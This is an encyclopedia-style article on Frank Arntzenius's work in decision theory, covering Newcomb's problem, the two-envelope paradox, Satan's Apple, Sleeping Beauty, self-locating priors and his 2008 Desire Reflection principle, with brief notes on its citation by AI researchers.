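# Frank Arntzenius's deliberational decision theory and its use in AI alignment debates

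## Arntzenius's career and his early papers on infinite decisions, 1997 to 2004

Deliberational decision theory is a theory of rational choice that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed in *No Regrets* (2007), which appeared in print in 2008. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will come of her acts. On most versions, she ranks the acts open to her and takes the best one. Arntzenius worried about cases in which the ranking keeps changing, because the surer she becomes that she will do one thing, the better another looks. He thought she should end her deliberation with degrees of belief about her own acts that further deliberation would not change. Philosophers have argued about the theory since then, as have researchers who ask how an ideal artificial agent would reason, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers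 there also cite an earlier paper of his on infinite decisions as a forerunner of policy selection, the idea that an agent should choose a whole plan of responses at once.

Arntzenius came to philosophy from physics. His career page, *Frank Arntzenius*, lists a first degree in physics at Groningen, two years' work in London for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and a doctorate at the London School of Economics, completed in 1987 with a dissertation on determinism, time reversibility and measurement. He taught at the University of Southern California from 1989 to 1998 and at Rutgers until 2007, when he moved to University College, Oxford. Most of his publications are in the philosophy of physics, on topics such as the direction of time, quantum mechanics and whether space consists of points. Other people have connected his work to AI, but he appears never to have written about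 it himself. Neither his own list of publications nor the bibliography on Philosophie.ch's *Frank Arntzenius*, with entries from 1990 to 2023, contains a title on the subject.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

In his early papers, Arntzenius takes a few ideas for granted. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. An agent who learns E updates by conditionalization, which means that her new credence in X is her old credence in X given E. If she thought it 80 percent likely that a guest would come by train given a road closure, then on learning only that the road is closed, she becomes 80 percent confident that the guest will come by train. Utility measures how much she values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent,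 that together guarantee her a loss. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. She would lose 20 cents either way. Many philosophers take exposure to a Dutch book as a sign of irrational credences.

Weighting outcomes by their probabilities leaves open which probabilities to use, and Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969, shows that the choice matters. The prizes are usually $1,000 and $1,000,000, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, but Arntzenius uses $1 and $10. In his version, Mary may take either box A alone or both A and B. Box B always holds $1. A predictor has already put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take only A, and has left it empty if he predicted that she would take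 both. Mary thinks he is 90 percent reliable whichever way she chooses.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT) an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. For Mary the sums are:

- box A alone: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- both boxes: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

So she should take only box A. Doing so doesn't fill the box, but it is good evidence that the box is full, and under EDT that evidence counts.

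Under causal decision theory (CDT) she ignores what an act is merely evidence for. Arntzenius uses David Lewis's formulation. The agent lists the causal situations she might be in, where a causal situation is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend causally on her acts. She works out the expected utility of each act within each situation, then averages the results using her present credence in each situation. The average is the act's causal utility:

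CU(act) = sum over situations K of Cr(K) × EU(act in K)

Mary's two situations are "A is empty" and "A holds $10". If her credence in the second is p, taking box A alone has a causal utility of 10p and taking both boxes has 10p + 1. Taking both is therefore better by a dollar whatever p is. People who take one box tend to leave richer, and defenders of EDT emphasize this. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality.

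### The two envelopes

The first of the papers on infinity concerned the two-envelope paradox. One of two sealed envelopes holds twice as much money as the other. A player picks one at random and may then swap. If her envelope holds x, the other holds either 2x or x/2, apparently with equal probability, so on average it is worth 1.25x and she should swap. But the same argument would have applied if she had picked the other envelope, and it applies again once she has swapped.

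In its simplest form, the argument rests on a confusion between an actual amount and an expected one. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, gives the example of a player who knows that the envelopes hold $50 and $100. Her expected value for either envelope is $75, but neither contains that amount. The other envelope also cannot be equally likely to hold double or half for every possible x, because the player would need to spread her credence evenly over infinitely many amounts. If her expected amount is finite, the other envelope cannot look better at every value of x.

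Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, described probability distributions with an infinite average that revive the puzzle even for a player whose credences are coherent. In one of them, the envelopes contain 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars with probability (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ, for n = 0, 1, 2, ..., and these probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the player opens her envelope and finds $4. The pair is either $2 and $4, which had probability 2/9, or $4 and $8, which had probability 4/27. The odds are three to two, so by conditionalization she has credence 3/5 that the other envelope holds $2 and 2/5 that it holds $8. Its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = $4.40. The same calculation gives 1.1x for every possible amount x above $1, and if she finds $1, she knows that the other envelope holds $2. She will want to swap whatever she finds, so it seems she should want to swap without looking.

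Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *The two envelope paradox and infinite expectations*, responded by considering gains and losses one size at a time. Speaks's course notes, *The two-envelope paradox* (2008), illustrate their point with $4. Swapping gains the player $4 if she has the $4 envelope from the pair $4 and $8, and loses her $4 if she has the $8 envelope from that pair. Since she picked at random, these chances are equal (2/27 each with Broome's numbers). The same holds for $1, $64 and every other power of two, so a player who has not looked in her envelope has no reason to swap.

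That shows that the conclusion is wrong but, as Speaks observes, not where the mistake is. The faulty step goes from "given any particular amount in my envelope, the other is worth more on average" to "the other is worth more on average". The step is sound when the expectations are finite, because the overall expectation is then a weighted average of the conditional ones. In Broome's case, the pair numbered n contributes 0.5 × (4/3)ⁿ to the expected value of an envelope. These contributions grow with n, so both envelopes have infinite expected value and neither has a higher one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* gives this diagnosis and refers readers to Arntzenius and McCarthy for it.

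The total expected gain from swapping envelopes depends on how the player groups the possibilities. If she groups them by the amount in her own envelope, every group has a positive expected gain. If she groups them by the amount in the other envelope, every group has a negative one, and if she groups them by pair, every group has an expected gain of zero. A total that depends on the grouping is no guide to action, which is close to John Norton's conclusion in his paper on the *Exchange paradox*. There is little agreement beyond this. Clark and Shackel, in *The Two-envelope Paradox*, deny that the strangeness of infinity explains the case away, and think that only the partial sums of the series resolve it. Ackermans distinguishes five variants of the infinite argument and thinks that one fails on formal grounds and four depend on a questionable decision rule.

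Arntzenius and McCarthy also posed a more troubling puzzle, which Speaks quotes. An immortal in Purgatory, who finds a day in Heaven exactly as good as a day in Hell is bad, plays a gamble for days in Heaven. The prize is always finite, but its expected value is infinite. The next morning God offers her another gamble if she gives up her winnings and spends that day in Hell. The expected value of playing again exceeds any finite prize, so she accepts every morning and spends eternity in Hell, even though each choice seemed sensible.

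### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, a draft of the article that *Mind* published in 2004, collected several puzzles of this kind and looked for a single treatment of them. The clearest is Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take whichever she likes. If she takes finitely many, she just eats them. If she takes infinitely many, God also expels her from the Garden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10, so Eve gets 0 if she takes nothing and −9 if she takes every piece.

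Satan invites her to think about one piece at a time. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, taking piece 1 gives her more apple without penalty. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave whether or not she takes piece 1, so she is better off taking it. Either way, she should take piece 1. The same argument applies to every other piece.

Suppose first that Eve must choose all her pieces at once. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan's reasoning is then a bad inference that resembles a good one. If a pair of green pants goes better than any other pair with whatever else someone might wear to a party, that person should wear the green pants. There are finitely many outfits, so one of them is best, and any outfit without the green pants can be improved. Eve, however, has no best selection, because adding one more piece improves any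 finite selection, while adding pieces without end leads to ruin. So she isn't obliged to take a piece just because taking it is better whatever else she does. Nor is there an exact number she should take. The three philosophers just rank the options and suggest a very large finite number.

The problem is harder if the pieces come one after another, faster and faster, so that Eve has made all her choices within an hour. It then matters whether she can bind herself, meaning fix her later choices in advance. If she can, she may commit to taking only the first million pieces, and the problem is the same as in the first version. If she cannot, she has to consider how taking this piece will affect what she does later. If she believes that taking it will lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it will lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse. But if she is sure that her present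 choice has no influence on later ones, she should take this piece and, by the same reasoning, every other piece. Resolving to stop after a million does not help, since the next piece will be worth taking when it arrives.

Arntzenius and his co-authors accept that Eve is rationally required to get herself expelled, and that agents like her are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind." To make the verdict easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only for her welfare. Adviser 37 cannot affect the others, so he should say yes to piece 37. If he thinks the others reason much as he does, his saying no is evidence that they will say no too, and an evidential decision theorist would count that in favour of refusing. The three describe themselves as causal decision theorists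 and do not count it. But EDT does not always prevent the expulsion. Meacham points out that an evidential Eve also gets herself expelled if she regards her choices about different pieces as evidentially independent.

The ability that would save Eve is demanding, because even a tiny chance of lapsing at each piece can defeat it. Jamie Dreier pointed out to them that if she has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece despite her intention not to, then with probability 1 she ends up taking infinitely many.

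Binding oneself in advance also helps in cases like Broome's envelopes. Suppose two friends agree to split their winnings from two tickets, A and B, which behave much like the envelopes. One friend learns the value of A and the other learns the value of B. Each may pay a cent to receive the difference between the other ticket and the one he knows about. Each expects to gain more than a cent, so both pay, but the two differences cancel and together they lose two cents. They have no conflict of interest and could foresee this loss, but they have no way to bind themselves beforehand to refuse the trade.

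### Dutch books with infinitely many bets

The 2004 paper has a second purpose, which is to stop philosophers from using infinite Dutch books to restrict what a rational agent may believe or want. One such book comes from Vann McGee. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers an endless list of bets:

| Bet | Wins | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1 if tails never comes |
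| 2 | $9 if the first tails is on toss 2 | $4 if it is on toss 1 |
| 3 | $21 if the first tails is on toss 3 | $10 if it is on toss 2 |

Each bet has a positive expected value. Bet 2, for instance, is worth 1/4 × 9 − 1/2 × 4 = 25 cents. Yet anyone who takes all the bets loses exactly a dollar. If the first tails comes on toss 1, she wins $3 and loses $4. If it comes on toss 2, she wins $9 and loses $10, and so on. This result requires stakes that grow without limit, which might suggest that a rational person's utilities must have an upper bound.

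Arntzenius and colleagues ask why losing to a Dutch book should count against a person's rationality. Their best answer is that someone who judges each bet favourable is committed to judging the whole package favourable, yet she can also work out that the package is a sure loss, so her judgments conflict. But the apple case shows that this commitment does not hold for infinite packages. Eve can consistently favour taking piece n for every n and oppose taking every piece, and the case does not involve probabilities. An infinite Dutch book therefore cannot show that utilities must be bounded, or that credences must be countably additive, meaning that the probability of an infinite disjunction of incompatible propositions always equals the sum of their separate probabilities. This conclusion does not affect arguments from Dutch books with finitely many bets.

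This seems the most secure part of the paper because it relies only on the version in which Eve chooses everything at once. Readers can accept it without accepting that a rational agent may end up in disaster through a series of separate choices.

This view has a consequence that Arntzenius and his two co-authors find counterintuitive. Suppose the angel Gabriel thinks that God will pick one of infinitely many numbered planets, each as likely as any other, and has credence 1/2 that the number will be odd. He can sort the numbers into groups of one odd and two even, ask which group contains God's choice, and know in advance that the answer will lower his credence in "odd" to 1/3. With groups of one odd and four even, it will fall to 1/5. He can therefore choose his later credence by choosing which question to ask, even though he always updates by ordinary conditionalization. Arntzenius and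 his co-authors accept this because they think the alternatives would have trouble with agents whose uncertainty covers a continuum of outcomes, such as the points on a dartboard.

Arntzenius returned to infinite totals in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity* (2014), which addresses the problem that a utilitarian cannot rank two worlds by total utility when the totals are infinite or undefined. He proposed comparing expected utilities instead, by matching counterparts across worlds, so that in many realistic cases the result does not depend on the order in which utilities are added.

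### Objections to the appeal to binding

Meacham criticizes the 2004 paper's excuse for Eve, which he states as the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. The paper does not state the principle in those words, but its authors confirmed to him that they held it. Meacham thinks the principle relies on a different decision problem, since an Eve who can bind herself has extra options. Her success in that problem is irrelevant to how a theory treats an Eve who cannot bind herself. He adds that omniscience would also be good to have, but nobody ignores a theory's bad results for agents who lack it.

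He grants that it would be unfair to blame CDT for a disaster that no rule could avoid, but some rules avoid this one. Under what he calls cohesive decision theory, the agent asks which overall strategy, covering every decision she might ever face, has the highest expected utility by her initial credences. She then does what that strategy prescribes for her current decision. If no strategy is best, as with the apple, she may follow one that comes close enough. Eve may then stop after some finite number of pieces, without needing great willpower or an earlier promise to herself.

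Arntzenius and colleagues had argued that there are no norms of rationality for whole sequences of choices beyond the norms for single choices, because people only ever face single choices. That argument does not apply to Meacham's proposal, which is a rule for single choices. The two sides still disagree about the million-and-first piece. The cohesive Eve refuses it although she knows that, as things stand, it would only benefit her, while the causal Eve takes it for that benefit and takes all the others for the same reason.

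The Binding Principle also protects evidential decision theory (EDT) from an objection, a result that the principle's defenders, as causal decision theorists, can hardly welcome. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist who sees the contents will take both. The predictor expects this, so she usually finds only the thousand dollars. Causal theorists have used the case to show that EDT makes people poor too. But an evidential agent who could bind herself would commit to one box before looking, and would find the million. Under the Binding Principle, her poverty when she cannot bind herself therefore does not count against EDT. The principle does not protect causal decision theory (CDT) in this way if the predictor made his prediction before the agent was born, because no commitment she makes can cause a different prediction.

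Money pump arguments may also fail. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her worse off than when she started. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that circular preferences are irrational. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) argues that agents in Eve's position are also open to a money pump, though nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. The paper considers two ways out: binding, and "deliberative dynamics", in which an agent's credences about her own choices shift as she deliberates. It concludes that money pump arguments are invalid if such remedies fail.

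In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz applies the notion of binding to his students' views. Many of them favoured taking one box, and most of those did not reason like evidential decision theorists, since they agreed that their argument supported taking one box even when both boxes were transparent. They thought that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there. Schwarz agrees that someone who hears about the setup before the prediction should commit if she can. But committing, in the sense of the 2004 paper, turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. She will end up with one box without having decided at the table to take only one, and Schwarz doubts that anyone could rationally decide that. He also takes the paper to conclude that an ideally rational agent needs the capacity to bind herself.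 Arntzenius and his co-authors were more cautious, at least in the draft, where they deny that lacking this capacity is a deficiency in rationality.

Some philosophers would go further and have people commit now to taking one box, in case they ever meet such a predictor. Schwarz answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but those committed to one-boxing in the original leave with $1,000 and the others with $1,001,000. Schwarz argues that one cannot say whether the commitment would make people richer without knowing which kind of demon is more common.

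## Sleeping Beauty and uncertainty about one's place in the world, 2002 to 2017

From 2002 Arntzenius wrote about agents who, unlike Eve and the envelope players, do not know who or where they are. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. A castaway who has lost count of the days might know the whole history of the world and still wonder whether today is Monday.

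Elga (2000) gave philosophers their standard example of uncertainty about one's place in the world in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. Beauty knows all this. The problem is to determine what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

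Elga's answer is 1/3. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so she should give those two possibilities equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin that evening. Heads-and-Monday should therefore get the same credence as tails-and-Monday, which makes all three possibilities 1/3. David Lewis answered 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake and has learned nothing relevant to the coin. An awkward consequence of his view is that if she then learns that it is Monday, conditionalization raises her credence in heads to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. "Double halfers" say 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday, and have to restrict conditionalization to do so. Most published positions are thirder,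 according to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026).

### Betting on the coin

In *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty*, Arntzenius (2002) argued that Beauty's bets depend on her decision theory as well as her credence, so asking how she should bet does not by itself settle what her credence should be. If the coin landed tails, she gets the same offer twice and will presumably respond the same way both times. Under CDT, she ignores the other waking because her present choice cannot affect it. Under EDT, she takes it into account because buying now is evidence that she also buys then.

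Suppose that at each waking she may pay p for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads, and that her credence in heads is c. A causal reasoner counts one ticket, so she expects to gain c − p and will pay up to c. An evidential reasoner counts two tickets if the coin landed tails:

c(1 − p) − (1 − c) × 2p

This is zero when p = c/(2 − c). The highest prices they will accept are:

| | Credence 1/2 in heads | Credence 1/3 in heads |
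|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoner | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Evidential reasoner | 1/3 | 1/5 |

Over the whole experiment, a policy of buying earns 1 − p half the time and loses 2p the other half, so it breaks even at p = 1/3. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer will both pay up to that price. The fact that Beauty should pay no more than 1/3 therefore supports thirding only if she already accepts CDT.

Arntzenius pointed out the dependence on decision theory before the Dutch books appeared. Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers in 2004, which works if they reason causally. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 45 cents, and on Sunday Beauty also takes a side bet that wins her 75 cents on tails and loses her 70 cents on heads. A causal halfer will accept both bets. On heads she makes 55 cents from her ticket and loses 70 on the side bet. On tails she loses 90 cents on two tickets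 and wins 75 on the side bet, so she loses 15 cents either way. Rachael Briggs concluded more generally, in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), that halfers do better with EDT and thirders with CDT. A similar book works against an evidential thirder, because she will sell the tickets too cheaply.

Conitzer (2015), however, in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, described a variant of the problem in which evidential reasoners are certain to lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument needs the extra assumption that Beauty's act is evidence about what she does at wakings where her information is different but "symmetric", as well as at wakings where it is exactly the same. An evidential halfer could deny this, but she would have to explain why her act in one situation is no evidence about what she does in such a similar one.

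### Shangri La and the prisoner

In *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003), Arntzenius used Sleeping Beauty and four other puzzles against two rules for changing one's mind. One was conditionalization. The other was Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, on which an agent should defer to her own future opinions:

Cr now(X, given that Cr later(X) = r) = r

Under van Fraassen's Reflection principle, a person who knows she will be 70 percent confident tomorrow that it will rain should be 70 percent confident of it today. Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book argument, in which someone who violates it can be led to accept bets at different times that together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius's 2008 theory relies on a similar principle for desires.

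In the first puzzle, a fair coin decides which of two roads a traveller takes to Shangri La. On heads she goes by the mountains, and on tails by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians of Shangri La will replace her memories of the journey with false memories of mountains as she enters. The coin lands heads. On the road she sees the mountains and is rightly certain of heads. When she arrives, she accurately remembers the mountains, but she would have the same vivid memory if she had come by sea, so her credence in heads should fall to 1/2. This violates conditionalization, which can never lower a certainty, and Reflection, because she could foresee the fall while on the road. Nobody has tampered with her memory, and she has made no mistake. According to Arntzenius, the violations arise because two different courses of experience can end in the same state, and once in that state she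 cannot tell which one she had.

In Arntzenius's prisoner example, a coin toss has decided a prisoner's fate. He knows that a friendly guard will turn off the light in his cell at midnight if the coin landed heads and leave it on if it landed tails. He has no clock. At six in the evening, his credence in heads is 1/2. At half past eleven the light is still on, as it would be whichever way the coin landed, but for all he can tell midnight has passed. Suppose he thinks it equally likely to be before or after midnight. Ignoring the light, he has four equally likely combinations of coin result and time. Because the light is on, he can rule out heads after midnight. Only one of the three remaining possibilities includes heads, so his credence in heads is 1/3. At six he could predict that he would be less confident of heads by half past eleven, even though he would learn nothing unexpected. Arntzenius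 attributes this shift to self-locating belief: the prisoner becomes less certain of the time over the evening, and his credence about the coin changes as a result.

Thirders reason about Beauty in much the same way. Arntzenius also argued for 1/3 by analogy, much as Cian Dorr had in 2002. In Dorr's version the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but after heads they use a weaker drug, so her memory of Monday returns within a minute of waking on Tuesday. At first she gives each of the four possibilities 1/4. When no memory returns she rules out heads-and-Tuesday, which leaves heads with 1/3. Darren Bradley objected that this Beauty could have discovered that it was Tuesday after heads, whereas the original Beauty would have slept through it. Ackermans tries to meet the objection by giving Beauty a lucid dream before each morning. While dreaming she gives heads-and-Monday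 1/4 and tails 1/2. Waking rules out heads-and-Tuesday, so her credence in heads becomes (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3, even though she could never have learned that it was Tuesday after heads. A halfer can still reply that the norms of rationality do not apply to sleepers.

Arntzenius's puzzles also cast doubt on van Fraassen's argument. On the mountain road, the traveller would pay 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she came by the mountains, and at Shangri La she would sell it back for 51 cents. If she went by sea, she would lose money in the same way on a ticket for the sea. Rescorla (2016) recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some philosophers concluded that something must be wrong with Dutch books whose bets come at different times. But such Dutch books are also a leading argument for conditionalization. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs instead proposed separating Dutch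 books that reveal incoherence from those that do not. This seems the better response, because the traveller loses money through being unable to rely on her future memory, which is a different sort of fault from holding conflicting opinions at a single time.

Others have denied that the puzzles threaten conditionalization. The LessWrong post *person moments make sense of anthropics* argues this in response to Arntzenius's paper, and adds that he had probably come to agree. The answer depends on which credences the agent conditionalizes. If she starts from yesterday's, the puzzles do threaten conditionalization. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a shift from one set of credences to a range of possible later ones can count as conditionalization, even in a larger space of possibilities, only if it satisfies a general form of Reflection, which the prisoner's shift does not. But the agent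 might instead have a fixed set of prior credences and conditionalize them at each moment on everything she then knows. The traveller's total evidence on arrival is that she seems to remember mountains, which is equally likely on either route, so her credence that she came by the mountains is 1/2. Arntzenius had adopted this approach by 2016. Reflection still fails when people lose evidence or lose track of the time, but this approach explains why.

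Conitzer (2016) described a failure that is harder to excuse, which arises under the Halfer Rule. Under this rule, Beauty updates her beliefs about the world only on the part of her evidence that is not self-locating. Researchers toss two coins and wake her on both days, showing her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday. If she sees heads, the rule treats her as having learned only that at least one coin landed heads. That leaves three equally likely combinations, and the coins match in one of them. The same reasoning applies if she sees tails. So on Sunday she assigns a match probability 1/2, even though she knows she will assign it 1/3 whatever she sees. She has no excuse for this change, because seeing one coin gives her no evidence about whether the other matches it.

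### Observers in a very large universe

If rational credences come from priors, an agent needs priors about where and who she is. These priors matter a great deal in cosmology. Ludwig Boltzmann pictured a fixed stock of particles interacting forever, so that every arrangement eventually occurs, including short-lived observers who form by chance out of chaos, which physicists call Boltzmann brains. On this theory, somebody somewhere makes every possible observation, so no observation contradicts it, although almost none of its observers see an orderly world.

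*Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius 2016, a draft of a chapter that appeared in 2017) begins with an example set in a hotel. You and 20 friends have taken all 21 rooms. Either 20 rooms are red or only one is, and you think these equally likely. You pick a room at random and find that it is red. You already knew that someone would be in a red room, but learning that you are in one favours the first possibility by twenty to one. Self-locating evidence can therefore bear on what the world is like.

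For finite worlds they propose a rule called Proportion. My prior credence that I have some property F, given a hypothesis H about the world, should equal the share of all observers' time that I would expect observers with F to take up if H is true. The rule counts heavily against a theory on which the world is full of Boltzmann brains, because observers drinking tea at a keyboard would then take up almost none of the total time. In Sleeping Beauty, it gives heads a credence of very nearly 1/3 in any realistic world, because two wakings take up twice as much time as one and barely change the total.

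The result is stranger when the coin decides how many observers exist. In a case of Nick Bostrom's, a machine creates one person in cell 1 and tosses a fair coin. On heads it also creates people in cells 2 to 100, and there is nobody else in the world. Someone who finds herself in cell 1 should, by Proportion, have this credence in heads:

(1/100 × 1/2) / (1/100 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/101

One could keep Beauty's credence at 1/2 by assigning higher prior probability to hypotheses on which there are more people. Dorr and Arntzenius think that would be worse, because people who knew only that the universe was finite would have to be confident that intelligent life evolves easily.

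Proportion still lets people draw some conclusions about astronomy without making observations. The physicist Sean Carroll complained that rules like it refute the theory that ten trillion intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti, because on that theory we should have expected to be lizards. Dorr and Arntzenius answer that the lizards hardly matter if there are quadrillions of observers elsewhere. If there are not, they accept the result and try to show that it is ordinary. Finding that our DNA has two base pairs, they argue, would clearly count against a theory on which nearly all creatures like us have three or more. They say the same about the number of toes, and they doubt that scales are so different. Schwarz, in *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*, thinks the rule doesn't have the result Carroll describes. The theory places the lizards near a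 star that we can point to, and so somewhere other than where we are, which means it does not make it likely that we are lizards.

Another problem is that "observer" has no sharp meaning. If rocks counted as observers, our evidence would favour worlds with few rocks. Dorr and Arntzenius accept that reasonable people may draw the line in somewhat different places, and note that the choice does not matter when the only question is how new evidence should change existing credences.

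In infinite worlds, as in the envelope problem, the answer can depend on how one groups the possibilities. Suppose an endless chessboard is made of black and white houses, with one person locked in each. The natural credence that one's own house is black is 1/2, but the residents can be listed so that every third one lives in a black house. Dorr and Arntzenius base the credence on the proportion of black houses within larger and larger spheres, arguing that this is much simpler than any listing that gives another answer. They have to give up the idea that credences should stay the same however one rearranges the observers.

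Sometimes two simple methods disagree. On an endless road, the houses west of a wall are 100 metres apart and those to the east are 10 kilometres apart. Larger and larger spheres give a credence of 100/101 to living in the west. Adding equal numbers of houses on each side gives 1/2. In such cases the two authors average:

Cr(I am F, given H) = sum over measures i of wᵢ × (expected value of μᵢ(F), given H)

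Each measure μᵢ is a simple way of assigning shares to properties, and simpler measures generally get larger weights wᵢ.

They apply this to eternal inflation, a theory in which space never stops producing new regions like ours. Cosmologists have several ways, called measures, of counting its infinitely many observers. On one measure, nearly everyone lives just after a local Big Bang and is dying from the heat. Our evidence is so improbable on that measure that the measure hardly affects our credences once we conditionalize on the evidence. The disagreement among measures is therefore no reason to reject the theory, as long as some simple measure makes our evidence reasonably likely.

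The drawback is that this approach relies mostly on simplicity, and nothing fixes the weights exactly. *Against Self-Location* (2024) uses Bertrand's paradox, in which different ways of spreading credence evenly give different answers, to argue that indifference and other popular constraints on self-locating credences are not a priori principles of rationality. Dorr and Arntzenius had already given up on proving that priors must take a particular form, so the remaining dispute is whether judgments of simplicity are good enough. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (2026), Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues find that abandoning indifference for priors biased against being a Boltzmann brain helps to avoid scepticism but creates new puzzles about deferring to chance and about Reflection.

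### Changing the credences to suit causal decision theory

In the table of bets, a causal thirder pays the price that is best over the whole experiment, although she considers only one waking at a time. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether self-locating credences can always lead causal reasoners to the best advance policy, meaning the plan an agent would want to have committed herself to beforehand, judged by evidential standards. They do not cite Arntzenius. They credit the basic result to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997) and refer readers to Briggs's 2010 paper.

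In Newcomb's problem, the agent might suspect that she is a simulation the predictor is running to find out what she will do. Taking one box causes him to put in the million if she is the simulation, and costs her $1,000 if she is the real agent. With credence 1/2 in each, the expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it.

Piccione and Rubinstein had shown that an agent's best advance policy is always one she can expect to follow without seeing any reason to deviate, provided two conditions hold. The only things that depend on her policy must be exact copies of her, and she must be a thirder in a general sense, with credence in each position proportional to how often she expects it to occur. Worse policies may also give her no reason to deviate. In one example, a woman plays a prisoner's dilemma with a twin whose choices partly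 track hers. Three policies are stable for her: always defecting, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. Of all possible policies, the third is the best to adopt in advance and the second is the worst.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and twins who are not copies, as long as their behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If their behaviour can change abruptly, there are problems in which no reasonable self-locating credences lead a causal reasoner to the best policy. "Reasonable" means roughly that she gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being somewhere she could not be.

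## The 2008 paper: foreseeable regret and deliberational equilibrium

Arntzenius had found that Reflection can fail for people who lose evidence or lose track of the time. In *No Regrets*, he set those cases aside and asked what a similar principle would require of desires. The title alludes to Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien", and he gives the name Piaf's maxim to the principle that someone who decides rationally should never know in advance that she will regret her choice. He argues that EDT violates the maxim in Newcomb's problem and that CDT violates it in other cases, then proposes a theory that satisfies it. He called both standard theories incoherent in the first preprint, from February 2007, but only unsatisfactory in the published article.

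### Desire Reflection

His precise version of the maxim is Desire Reflection. The desirability of something to a person now should equal the desirability she expects it to have for her later:

Des now(X) = E now(Des later(X))

Here E is the average weighted by her present credences. The formula is modelled on Belief Reflection, which requires the same of credences. The formula allows tastes to change, so someone who likes bananas today may know that she will like oranges tomorrow. But she should not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

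Arntzenius supports the principle with a money pump. A woman has a standing order for orange juice. She would pay 10 cents today to switch the day after tomorrow's order to coffee, and she knows that tomorrow she would pay another 10 cents to switch it back. Arntzenius admits that she might foresee the second payment and refuse the first, but he still finds such predictable reversals worrying.

His argument needs only Weak Desire Reflection, which says that conditionalizing on new evidence should never by itself make you violate Desire Reflection. If a friend who started with your credences and utilities has since learned something he may not tell you, and he advises you how to act, you should surely listen. Your better-informed future self is in the same position as this friend, so you should defer to her preferences too.

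### Mary looks in the boxes

EDT breaks the weak principle in a variant of Newcomb's problem. Mary types her choice into a computer, and the game-master will act on it an hour later. In the meantime she sees what is in the boxes. By then she is not completely sure what she typed, so she can still ask which choice she would prefer to have made. Her expected utilities under EDT are:

| | Box A alone | Both boxes |
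|---|---|---|
| Before she looks | 9 | 2 |
| If she sees that A is empty | 0 | 1 |
| If she sees $10 in A | 10 | 11 |

She prefers box A alone at first, although she knows that she will prefer both boxes whatever she sees.

The reversal occurs because EDT relies on credences conditional on acts. Belief Reflection guarantees that Mary's expected later credence in a full box equals her present credence, q, but it doesn't guarantee the same for her credence in a full box *given that she takes only A*. That conditional credence is now 0.9 and will be either 1 or 0 once she has looked, so its expected later value is q. The expected value of taking only A would stay the same only if 10q = 9, and that of taking both boxes only if 10q + 1 = 2. No value of q satisfies both equations.

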